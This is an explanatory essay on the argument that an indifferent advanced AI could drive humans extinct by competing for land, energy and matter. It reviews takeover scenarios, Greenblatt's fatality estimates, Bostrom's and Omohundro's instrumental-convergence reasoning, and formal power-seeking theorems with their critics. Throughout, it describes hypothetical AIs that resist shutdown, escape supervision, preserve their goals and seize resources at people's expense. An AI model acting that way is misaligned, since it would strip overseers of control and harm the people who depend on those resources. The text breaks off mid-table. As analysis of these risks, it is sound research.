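# How an indifferent advanced AI might consume the biosphere: human extinction through competition for resources

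## What the claim says and where it came from

Some AI researchers and philosophers argue that a very capable AI could cause human extinction without wanting to harm people. Its goal would require energy, land and raw materials that people also depend on to live. If it took enough of these without regard for who else needed them, people would die from the resulting shortages or damage. Most versions of the argument concern a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

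Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tell one version as a story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. Around 2030, robots with the rights of legal persons take over nearly all paid work, and people become a minority of consumers and then of voters. In one region after another, farming pays less than covering the fields with solar panels and other equipment for machines. Food runs short, and pollution that doesn't harm machines builds up in some places. Agriculture ends worldwide, and within a few years most of the people still alive starve or die of other side effects. Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, wrote the story for people who hear warnings of extinction and ask how it could happen. They do not present it as a forecast.

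### Three ways an AI could kill people

The claim is that an AI could kill people by using up what they live on. It does not cover an AI that kills people because it wants them dead or because they stand in its way.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt sorts the possible deaths in nearly the same way and gives rough odds for each route, assuming that AIs have already seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions. He puts the chance of extinction at about 4 per cent from an active wish to kill, which might arise because people figure so heavily in an AI's training, and about 5 per cent from killing to win or keep power. He gives industrial expansion, which would kill people as a by-product, a 15 per cent chance of causing extinction and a 25 per cent chance of killing a large fraction of people.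 Overall, he estimates a one-in-four chance of extinction and expects about half of all living people to die. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the ranking probably deserves more attention than the figures. Even the ranking is close when measured by expected deaths. On his numbers, industrial expansion kills roughly 30 per cent of people, and the struggle for power kills about 25 per cent of those whom industry has not already driven to extinction.

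One way to tell the routes apart is to ask how the AI's goals would be affected if people survived everything it did. If their survival would itself count as a failure, killing them was one of its goals. If their survival would endanger its other plans, they were an obstacle. If it would make no difference, their deaths would have been a by-product.

An AI that was indifferent to people would probably start deliberately removing them as obstacles as soon as they objected. Critch and Tsimerman's story is a scenario of unintentional death, but it includes deliberate killing, because some people turn to violent protest and the machines kill them as pests. Greenblatt's category of industrial expansion also includes killing people who mildly get in the way.

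A by-product also differs from an accident, because those who cause it may foresee it without intending it. A superintelligence would presumably foresee that people would starve once the farmland was gone. Critch and Tsimerman classify their scenario as unintentional even though many of those involved accept the outcome as an inevitable side effect of industrial progress.

### Extinction, mass death and disempowerment

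An AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone, though the two outcomes are often mentioned together as if it would. Redwood Research counts an outcome as extinction only if every human is dead within 300 years of a takeover and because of it. Mass death is a weaker outcome, since billions could die and still leave survivors. Critch and Tsimerman use "omnicide" to mean the killing of all or almost all humans, so the term covers some cases of both but excludes extinction through falling birth rates.

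Disempowerment means the lasting loss of human control over the future, whether or not people die, though *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* uses the word mainly for perpetual oppression or extinction. Every takeover in Greenblatt's sense disempowers humanity by definition, but he still thinks extinction is the less likely result. Evidence that AIs will end up in control is therefore not enough to establish whether people will starve.

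Greenblatt describes an AI that boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere while keeping some people alive in a shelter. In that case humanity would survive, but nearly all other life would go extinct.

### Goals, misalignment and indifference

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve another goal, as a stamp collector wants money to buy stamps. In this argument, the AI wants solar panels and mines only as instrumental goals. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "instrumental convergence" to the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones, such as gaining resources. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If so, a highly intelligent AI would not necessarily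 care about people.

Indifference means giving no weight, for or against, to whether humans and other living things survive. The argument requires indifference, and misalignment is only one way an AI could become indifferent. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers intended, but it might still care a little about people. An AI could also do exactly what its owners meant it to do and be indifferent to everyone else. Critch and Tsimerman's story comes close to this, because no programmer makes a fatal mistake and the fields go to the machines through the ordinary pursuit of profit.

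### From Minsky's theorem-prover to Torres's biosphere

The oldest illustration probably comes from Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory. He imagined a machine assigned to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that takes over the Earth's resources to build more supercomputers for the job. It is hard to establish when he first said this. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credited the idea to him in the 2003 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, while the entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that it "possibly originates" with him. In that entry's version, the machine converts all the matter in the solar system into computing material. The entry also cites a fuller discussion in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, in a section on the "subgoal stomp", his term for an error in which a subgoal overrides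 the goals it was supposed to serve. Minsky found such scenarios hard to take seriously because he trusted people to test an AI thoroughly before using it.

By March 1999 Bostrom had made the general argument on a mailing list, writing that if a superintelligence were even slightly better off with our atoms than without them, everyone could end up dead, unless people had made sure it was ethical. Brown (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, replied that it would find atoms boring because moving matter in bulk is slow. To a mind running 10^12 times faster than a human one, a day of construction would feel like more than two billion years. Brown thought such a mind would turn a few cubic metres of matter into a computer and then leave, either for a custom-made reality, if physics allows one, or for wherever conditions suited it best, perhaps the surface of a neutron star.

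The reply works only for an AI whose goals mostly involve thinking. Four years later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom described an AI whose goal requires matter. He supposes that a well-meaning team of programmers mistakenly builds a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It turns the whole Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change the goal. He chose paperclips as an arbitrary goal that nobody could mistake for malice. The paper also partly answers Brown. Once the hardware exists, copying an artificial mind costs almost nothing, so a superintelligence would not have to choose between leaving the Earth and using it.

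Despite his paperclip example, Bostrom concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if superintelligence were built as soon as possible, with great care. He thought that people would build it sooner or later, and that it could protect them from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

The best-known line is Yudkowsky's statement that the AI does not hate people or love them, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." It appears to have been first printed in Yudkowsky (2008), the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, though his draft carries a 2007 copyright date. The line comes from a passage about molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has learned to predict how proteins fold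 and obtains such machinery in about a week, after which it could rearrange all the matter in the solar system. He acknowledges that he invented the scenario.

The argument is more plausible when it concerns the farmland, sunlight and tolerable temperatures that people need to survive. This version doesn't require atom-by-atom machinery or a one-week timetable. Quoted alone, the line suggests that an AI would want human bodies themselves, but they hold a tiny part of the Earth's matter and an AI would hardly need to harvest them.

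Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, extended the argument from people to all life. Torres (2022) argues in *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?* that the reasons for expecting a superintelligence to destroy humanity are equally reasons for expecting it to destroy the biosphere, so the danger is fundamentally environmental. Torres compares it to climate change, an unintended result of many people burning fuel for other purposes. A machine told to cure cancer might convert the planet into cancer laboratories, destroying forests as well as cities. Torres calls for a movement like Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest group, to press for research towards such systems to be strictly regulated or stopped.

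The environmental framing fits the by-product route better than the older talk of rebellious machines did. Not all of Torres's examples fit the framing, though. In one, an AI ordered to bring about world peace deliberately kills people by launching every nuclear weapon, because a world without people has no wars. Torres also relies on the point that a small probability multiplied by an enormous loss makes a large risk. This may be a good reason to pay attention to the argument, but it doesn't support any particular step of it.

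### The argument in six premises

Told as a story, the argument is hard to criticise, because an objection to one step tends to meet a reply about another. Numbered premises make this more difficult. An argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, takes apart Bostrom's later book in this way. One of its premises is that a superintelligence could bring any resources on Earth, humans included, under its control. The version about resources needs six:

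1. The AI has open-ended goals, meaning goals that more resources can always serve better, and human survival is irrelevant to them.
2. Such goals call for more energy, matter and land than the AI already has.
3. The AI is free to take them.
4. The industry it runs can grow to planetary scale.
5. Industry on that scale destroys the physical conditions of human life, or puts food, land and energy out of people's reach.
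6. The AI has no sufficient reason to hold back.

If all six are true, people die out, along with much or all of the other life that depends on the Earth's surface. "The AI" may mean one system or many competing systems.

The conclusion needs all six premises, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the six together would have about a 26 per cent chance. This low figure is less reassuring than it seems, because people could still be in danger if a premise were false. An AI with modest goals, for example, could still kill people who threatened to switch it off. The argument about competition for resources would then fail, but the other two routes would remain possible.

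The argument about resources assumes its third premise, that AI systems could escape supervision, or outwit and overpower the people who run them. Whether they could is a separate debate. Torres does offer one reason to think so. A mind a million times faster than ours would experience one minute as roughly two years, which would give it plenty of time to stop anyone from shutting it down. But thinking faster would not by itself give an AI system factories or armies.

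How the AI gains its freedom also affects how people would die. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin argues against Greenblatt that humans would fight back. Explosive industrial growth would kill people as bystanders only if they lost all their power almost at once, which Levin thinks unlikely. He expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. If he is right, much of the killing by an AI that seized power over months or years would happen during the struggle, and competition for resources would at most kill the survivors. Critch and Tsimerman avoid this difficulty because the AI in their scenario doesn't seize power. Humans gradually hand over work, money and votes, and have nothing left to fight with when food runs short. This requires people to keep giving up control for years while they could still take it back.

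## Why most goals would call for more energy and matter

The second premise, that an AI's goals would call for more energy, matter and land than it has, goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He presented the paper in a March 2008 talk, whose transcript appeared as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Omohundro argued that any sufficiently advanced AI would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless its designers explicitly counteract them. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Extra computers would help it win, so it has a reason to break into other people's machines. Space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work) help with almost every goal, and the goal of winning at chess gives the robot no reason to avoid harming whoever had them before. Omohundro's later *Rational agents have universal drives*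 (2013) adds that an AI would prefer to get resources sooner, since it could use them for longer and keep rivals from getting them.

The argument assumes an AI that pursues its goal consistently. Omohundro bases this on a theorem in economics. According to the theorem, an agent will sometimes lose resources and get nothing in return unless it behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles. Omohundro expects an AI that can rewrite itself to remove such flaws. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the theorem doesn't directly imply this. The theorem shows that inconsistency can waste resources, but perfect consistency has drawbacks too, because no real agent can calculate the expected utility of every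 action.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because filing a tax return serves many of a person's goals, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. In his thesis of instrumental convergence, he claims only that many intelligent agents will probably pursue resources. He argues that the value of resources depends on technology. A superintelligence with mature technology could turn raw matter and energy into faster computers, backups and defences, and such projects could easily use more than one planet. It might therefore want far more than the hardware needed to run its own mind, even if it had no interest in status, which is largely why people pile up wealth. With self-copying spacecraft, expansion would take so few resources that it would be worthwhile even if each new star system added very little.

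Bostrom makes this strong claim only about a superintelligence with no serious rivals. An agent that lacks easy ways to gather resources, or to turn them into something useful, may do better to use what it has. The same may be true of an agent among equals, particularly if the others have already claimed everything within reach. He admits that nobody yet understands the strategic position of an AI that is unsure whether it has rivals. The claim wouldn't cover an AI in its early years, with few robots and many competitors.

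Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the book's website, they attribute the danger to indifference rather than malice. They compare resources to fuel, which nearly every driver needs whatever the destination. They also no longer assume that the AI has a single absurd goal. The superintelligence they describe may care about ten million strange things, none of which would be best served by happy and free humans. However, much of the website's list of likely AI behaviour concerns hiding from people and preventing rival AIs, which has more to do with the struggle for power than with competition for resources.

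### A universe divided into regions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) expressed the argument mathematically to test the idea that a powerful AI with no interest in people would ignore them.

Their model divides the universe into *n* regions, each of which is in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action in each region, and the action moves that region to a new state. The agent also has a pool of resources, which it shares out among the regions. What it puts into a region determines what it can do there. Actions may use up resources or yield new ones, which go back into the pool. Resources include technology as well as energy and matter, because a machine also makes new actions possible. When the agent stops, it adds up its scores for the final states of all the regions:

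*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

Here *s*₁ is the final state of region 1 and *U*₁ is the agent's score for it. The agent carries out the feasible plan with the highest total.

Suppose people live in region *h*. The agent is indifferent to *h* if its score for *h* is the same whatever happens there, whether the region holds thriving cities or bare rock. Anything it does in *h* is then meant to raise its scores for other regions.

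Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions in a region a "cheap lunch" if every action gives back whatever resources went into it and at least one gives back something more. They have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Under their definition, though, a panel that takes years to return that energy qualifies only if building and running it count as one action. A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan if it doesn't need resources that the plan is using in other regions.

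They prove three theorems about a region with a compatible cheap lunch:

1. If the agent is indifferent to the region, at least one of its best plans extracts resources there.
2. If those resources would also let an indifferent agent score higher elsewhere than it ever could without them, all of its best plans extract resources there.
3. If the agent does care about the region, all of its best plans still extract resources there, provided that the gain elsewhere is greater than the largest difference the region's state could make to its score.

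The agent therefore loses something by leaving *h* alone unless it has no use for what it would get, extraction uses more resources than it yields, or it cares enough about *h* to outweigh the gain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the proofs are easy and that anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious will think the theorems trivial.

The theorems are also weaker than they may sound, because they show only that the agent takes something from *h*, which could be as little as a single tree. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy example, the Bit Universe, to show how a region could be stripped bare. Each region is a string of *m* symbols, each of them 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and releases one unit of energy. Changing a 0 into a 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible but gives no weight to those in region *h*. As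 long as the other regions contain at least *m* zeros, every best plan burns all the symbols in *h* or all but one.

If the agent gives *h* some weight, it turns some of the symbols there into 1s and burns nearly all the other zeros. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that even an AI with preferences about the human region would probably not leave it as people want it. But this conclusion depends on the Bit Universe's scoring rule, under which an agent can care about a region only by wanting more 1s in it. An agent that valued the existing pattern would leave it intact whenever it valued the pattern more than the energy.

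### A habitat worth ten units

Suppose a habitat would yield 10 units of energy to an AI and take 3 units to exploit. Each unit of energy used elsewhere adds one point to the AI's score, perhaps by making one more paperclip. An indifferent AI with 3 units available gains a net 7 points by taking the habitat. The gain is the same whether the habitat contains a few beetles or a million people.

The AI leaves the habitat alone if it values it intact at more than 7 points. At 6 points, it still destroys the habitat, although it values it almost as much as what it could achieve with the energy. It also holds off if exploiting the habitat would take more than 10 units of energy, for instance because the inhabitants can defend themselves. And it has no reason to act if it has already fully met its goal, because another 7 units would not raise its score.

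Trade could also save the habitat. If the inhabitants offered work worth 8 units on condition that their home stayed intact, the AI would accept. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue against the AI researchers Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, who expected intelligent machines to behave well because cooperation is beneficial. In the model, cooperation benefits the AI only while it can't get more by taking the inhabitants' resources.

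Another objection, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute to the physicist Frank Tipler, is that resources are so plentiful elsewhere that an AI would have no need of ours. But if an AI can use 3 units of resources to get either 10 from the habitat or 20 from an asteroid, it can mine the asteroid first, then use 3 of the 20 units to exploit the habitat and end up with 27. Plentiful resources elsewhere may delay the habitat's exploitation, but they prevent it only if exploiting the habitat would bring no net gain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find it hard to believe that this is true of the Earth. They estimate that a square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter. Burning all the living matter on a piece of land would therefore release only as much energy as about ten days of sunlight there, so an AI looking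 for energy would have much more reason to take the land to collect sunlight than to burn the organisms on it.

### What the model excludes

| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The agent always finds the best plan | Agents that overlook options, use rules of thumb or settle for a good enough plan |
| Each action has a single, known result | Uncertainty, and so any wish to make success more certain |
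| Only the final state counts | Impatience, and rules about how the agent may act |
| Each region has its own separate score | Goals about how regions relate to one another |
| Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources | Pollution, heat or other damage that spreads |
| Spare resources never do harm | Storage costs, and wealth that makes the agent a target |
| The agent stands outside the world, with no equals | Switching the agent off, and bargaining between rivals |

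Some of these exclusions make the danger look smaller. For example, the model leaves out damage that spreads between regions, so an agent can't ruin the human region by running factories next door. Most of the other exclusions make the agent more ruthless than a real AI might be. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that no real system can maximise perfectly and that their model can't predict when a limited system would start to behave like the model's agent. They argue that a powerful system that only roughly maximised would very likely strip the same regions if it could work out how.

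The model also does not show how strongly real AIs would pursue resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the general claim that most goals would lead an AI to seek power, but concludes that it may have little predictive value. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that no leading defence of the claim is strong enough to support the fear of a takeover.

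### Goals with a limit

An AI that has fully met its goal has no use for the habitat's energy, so the theorem that it must take the habitat no longer applies. In the model, some of the best plans then take the habitat and others leave it, and the AI's goal gives it no reason to prefer either. If taking the habitat involved even a slight net loss, or if the AI slightly preferred the habitat as it is, the AI would leave it alone. The same happens in the Bit Universe. If only 5 zeros are left elsewhere and region *h* has 100 symbols, the agent needs to burn 5 of them and has no reason to burn the other 95.

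Whether an AI's goals are open-ended therefore matters a great deal, but even a goal with a limit can require enormous resources. An AI that wants 10³⁰ paperclips weighing a gram each has a bounded goal, yet it would need about 170 times the mass of the Earth. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, also on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that would be content with a few solar systems. It could get them without killing anyone, but it would begin on Earth, where the nearest materials are, and if it were indifferent to people it wouldn't necessarily bother to work around them. The first premise is therefore stronger than the argument needs. The AI's goal can be limited, as long as it requires more than the AI can get without taking resources that people depend on to live.

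Many goals have diminishing returns, so that each extra unit of energy helps less than the one before. Suppose the AI's score is the square root of the energy it has. If it has 9 units, taking the habitat's 7 units raises its score from 3 to 4. If it already has 10,000 units, the same 7 raise its score by only about 0.035. A completely indifferent AI takes the habitat in both cases, because its score still rises. An AI that cared about the habitat would have to value it at more than 1 point to spare it in the first case, but 0.04 points would be enough in the second. Diminishing returns therefore help only if the AI cares at least a little about living things.

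An impatient AI discounts the future, valuing energy less the later it arrives. Suppose that each year of delay divides the value of energy by 1.1, and that the AI must use the 3 units at once. It will go ahead if the 10 units arrive within about twelve and a half years. If each year divides the value by 1.5, they must arrive within about three. Postponing the whole project does not change whether it is worthwhile, because the delay reduces the value of the energy used and the energy gained by the same factor. Bostrom uses this point to argue that even an AI that discounted the future heavily would never stop expanding. His argument holds if each new probe quickly returns more energy than it uses. Impatience does rule out projects with slow returns, but it would do little to protect people, since the nearest resources are on Earth.

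The model leaves out goals about how things are done, because its agent cares only about the final state. A real AI might have such goals. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, which would have a reason to stay small. An AI with a firm rule against taking inhabited land would refuse the habitat whether the gain was 7 units or 7 million. Most rules of conduct would protect much less. A scrupulously honest AI, for example, could openly clear a forest for its computers. A protective rule would have to cover the taking itself, including anything done on the AI's behalf by its successors or those it hired.

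Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI with many goals is unlikely to be satisfied, even if most of its goals have limits. People want only so much oxygen, but they go on wanting to improve the world, so their wants as a whole have no limit. Once an AI had met its limited goals, it would put everything left over toward any open-ended one, however little that goal mattered before. If an AI had 100 goals and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of being open-ended, the chance of at least one would be about 87 per cent. But goals produced by the same training probably wouldn't be independent. Having many goals also makes it more likely that at least one would give the AI a reason to leave living things alone.

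### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom doubts that a small goal would limit the resources an AI acquires. His example is an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely sure that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it checks again and acquires more resources to improve the checks. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI whose only goal is to paint one car red. It could always use more energy to make sure the car is red and to build defences against anyone who might paint it blue.

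Bostrom adds the condition that getting the extra resources must have no downside that matters to the agent. This condition is hard to meet. Suppose the AI is already 99.99 per cent sure of its 32 paperclips. All the energy in the universe could raise its chance of success by at most 0.01 percentage points. If seizing the habitat carries more than a 1 in 10,000 risk that people will fight back and wreck the project, the AI does better not to seize it. An AI with an open-ended goal would take far greater risks. If it scored a point for each unit of energy and had 100 units, it would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of losing them all for a 0.1 per cent chance of getting a million.

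With a bounded goal, the argument therefore depends more on the third premise, that the AI is free to take what it wants, and "free" would have to mean at almost no risk. If people are likely to switch the AI off or melt down its paperclips, its chance of success starts lower, so it has more to gain by acting, but it would then be treating people as obstacles.

Designers might avoid the endless checking by building an AI that "satisfices", or accepts any plan that is good enough. Such an AI could treat 99.9 per cent certainty as success and stop there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that building a second, powerful AI to pursue the goal without restraint would also be good enough. *Can we just make it lazy?*, on the book's website, makes the same point with the example of a lazy person who finds an easy way to create a hard-working servant.

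This reply shows only that a satisficing AI might build such a servant, not that it would, since many other plans would also be good enough. Making 32 paperclips and stopping is surely less work than designing a new mind. But if the task were to cure cancer, building the servant might well be easier.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on a prediction about training. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they argue that planning that pushes the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than planning that pushes only a little and avoids building anything that pushes harder. They expect training for laziness to produce a superficial fix that would not last in a superintelligence. They present this as a recurring lesson of past research but do not prove it. Their commercial argument is easier to accept. Companies sell AIs that work hard on difficult tasks and would earn less from lazy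 ones.

Some AIs may have wants that are easy to meet. An AI might want its developers to reinforce its behaviour, for example, which they could easily do. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends meeting such wants, but warns that this won't work indefinitely, because AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would be at high risk of taking control even if their wants were easy to meet. The paperclip calculation suggests one reason: if taking control carried almost no risk, an AI could do it just to be very slightly more certain of getting what it wants.

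## How strong the pull toward resources is

Benson-Tilsen and Soares worked out what an agent would do if its goal were known. Nobody knows what a superintelligence would want, so the second premise also needs a reason to think that most of its possible goals would push it in the same direction. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give a mathematical reason in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and most later theorems on the subject build on theirs.

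### A junction with three exits

Suppose an agent can move left or right. Left leads to outcome A, where the agent stays for good. Right leads to a junction, from which it can go on to B, C or D and stay there. We don't know how much the agent values each outcome, so we can treat the four values as independent random draws from one distribution. Each outcome then has a one-in-four chance of being the agent's favourite, so the favourite lies beyond the junction three times in four. In those cases the agent goes right, provided it is patient enough not to mind the extra step. If the junction had 99 exits, the agent would go right 99 times in 100, because more of the outcomes it might prefer lie in that direction, even though it doesn't value the junction itself.

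Turner and colleagues reach a similar result without choosing a distribution. They take any goal and swap its values among the outcomes. For example, an agent might value the four outcomes at 9, 5, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign those numbers, and only 6 give the 9 to A. The other 18 favour going right, and the count is the same for any four different numbers. When they write that "most" goals favour a move, they mean that for any starting goal, at least as many of its reshuffled versions favour the move as favour the alternative.

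"At least half" is a weak sense of "most". Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised the lower bound to three-quarters for a small environment much like this one, with one shutdown state and three others where the agent can settle. They add that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one goal in a million would make dying immediately the player's best option.

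Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In symbols, the power of an agent in position *s* is:

Power(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × the average, over possible goals, of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the value a goal gives to position *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the highest total score the agent can get starting from *s*. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience, so a point that arrives one step later counts for *γ* points now. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent is already at *s* and can't change that. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. If values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, outcome A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

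Turner and colleagues then prove that keeping options open is usually the best move. If everything the agent could do after going left has an exact counterpart among the things it could do after going right, then going right is at least as good for most goals, however patient the agent is. Real environments seldom match up so neatly, so they also study a perfectly patient agent, which cares only about its average score in the long run. For any given state, most goals don't lead such an agent to settle there permanently. Shutdown is a state with no way out, so the agent tends to avoid it.

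### From options to solar panels

None of these theorems is about energy or matter. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. The conjecture is plausible because energy and materials open up many further options, but acquiring them takes far more effort than reaching the junction in the example, which is one step away. A solar farm takes labour, materials and years to build.

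An appendix to their paper shows why the drawbacks of gaining power matter. In its example, an agent can move to either of two positions. One gives access to everything the other does and one thing more, and its power is 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the other. Yet two-thirds of random goals favour the less powerful position, because for them the extra power is a detour.

The theorems also assume that the agent always finds the best plan and that its world has a finite number of states, all of which it can observe. Turner and colleagues point out that trained AI systems rarely behave optimally, and they say they have not proved that a superintelligence would seek power. Turner later extended the theory from optimal plans to trained systems in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

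Thorstad objects that proving an AI would avoid shutdown doesn't show that it would set out to take everything, though it would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already doing so. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is also compatible with kindness, since an AI that wanted to save the whales would want to be in a good position to save them.

### What counts as one outcome

Thorstad's most damaging objection is to how the outcomes are counted. Suppose designers replace outcome A with what he calls Dreamland, a network of, say, ten states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Ten of the thirteen final outcomes are now in Dreamland. The agent went to the junction three times in four under the earlier reasoning, and under the same reasoning it now goes to Dreamland ten times in thirteen.

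If we accept this result, the danger has an easy fix, since designers could offer every AI a Dreamland and most would choose to enter. A more sensible response is that an intelligent agent would see that the ten states are nearly alike and value them nearly equally. But then we can infer little about what an agent will do from the number of states, and the three-in-four figure is also much less reliable, because it depends on counting A as one outcome and B, C and D as three.

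The argument about resources can withstand this objection better than the argument about shutdown. Extra energy makes a difference however anyone divides up the outcomes, since an agent with twice as much energy can make roughly twice as many paperclips, telescopes or proofs. But this defence assumes that AIs' goals concern things that energy helps to produce, and counting outcomes was supposed to make such assumptions about goals unnecessary.

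Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about a particular agent by reshuffling its goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Those values can be swapped on paper, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of reshuffled versions of him that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. An AI that learned its values from reasonably well-chosen examples would be in a similar position. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good goal, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. The theorems can't show how often training fails to produce the intended goal, which is a question about machine learning.

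### Random desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), grants for the sake of argument that nobody can predict a superintelligence's desires and treats them as a random sample from all possible desires. He then asks which choices would become more likely. He assumes that every possible course of the world has the same expected value for the AI, that its actual value is equally likely to fall above or below that level by any given amount, and that knowing how much the AI likes one course doesn't help predict how much it likes another.

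If such an AI faces a single choice between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either, however useful one looks. With three options, it has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing any given one, and with four, at least 12.5 per cent. However, Gallow finds three biases.

The AI is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. The value of an option that might lead to many different worlds is an average over those worlds, so it tends to be middling. An option with a predictable result is more often very good or very bad, so it is more often the best one available. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration, where values follow a normal distribution, the AI chooses the three options with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

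The AI also tends to prefer options that leave it more choices later. Suppose it is offered a different prize each day and can either take the prize, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes, the first has only a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so it probably waits. The same reasoning applies in the junction example, and Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues on this point.

Finally, the AI tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it will soon choose between *a* and *b*, and can first change its desires so that it is sure to pick *a*. Changing them leads to one particular world, while keeping them lets it choose whichever of two other worlds it likes better. If the values it assigns to the three worlds come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times in three. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute this tendency in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*,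 arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow finds no general bias toward gaining resources, improving technology or staying alive. He shows that a preference for more choices is not always a preference for survival. In his example, an AI can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Every plan except taking the safe option at once begins with pulling the trigger, so an AI that picks a complete plan in advance and sticks to it will probably play.

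Gallow also distinguishes between what is useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. A common reply is that a superintelligence could acquire resources with very little effort. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that the drawbacks are small has already assumed something about the AI's desires.

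The disagreement is over what AIs would care about. Gallow's random AI can care about how things happen as well as how they end. It might want above all to calculate the digits of pi and still dislike stopping to turn people's atoms into something useful. Under his sampling rule, the AI is as likely to dislike the act of taking resources as to like it, so their usefulness is only a small influence among thousands of other random likes and dislikes. An AI that cares only about the number of paperclips has no such preferences and mines whenever mining leads to more paperclips. The pull toward resources would be strong if most AIs were like that, but if most had rich preferences about their own conduct, it would be much weaker and might be toward resources or away from them.

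The best reply to Gallow is therefore that his sampling is the wrong way to model our ignorance of what an AI will want. People build AIs to do jobs, and an AI trained to do a job seems more likely to end up with a few strong desires than with a separate preference about every possible history of the world. Replying to comments on a draft, Gallow agreed that this was the place to object, but asked his critics which distribution he should use instead. His question is fair, because without some evidence about what training produces, the claim that an AI would have a few strong desires is also a guess.

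A bias toward an outcome can also exist without making that outcome likely. Gallow notes that people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but that both answers are unlikely. Even if a random superintelligence were more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, it might be unlikely to do either.

### When more power predicts a choice

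Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. He describes an agent's position by the set of plans open to it, treating each plan as a gamble that gives every possible outcome some probability. An agent with more power has a wider range of gambles to choose from. Tarsney assumes that no outcome is special in advance, that no goal is ruled out, and that the agent cares about something. This is less than Gallow assumes about goals, and it doesn't require the agent's values for different outcomes to be independent.

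"A wider range" can mean several things, and Tarsney proves a different result for each.

| What the more powerful position offers | How a random agent chooses between the two |
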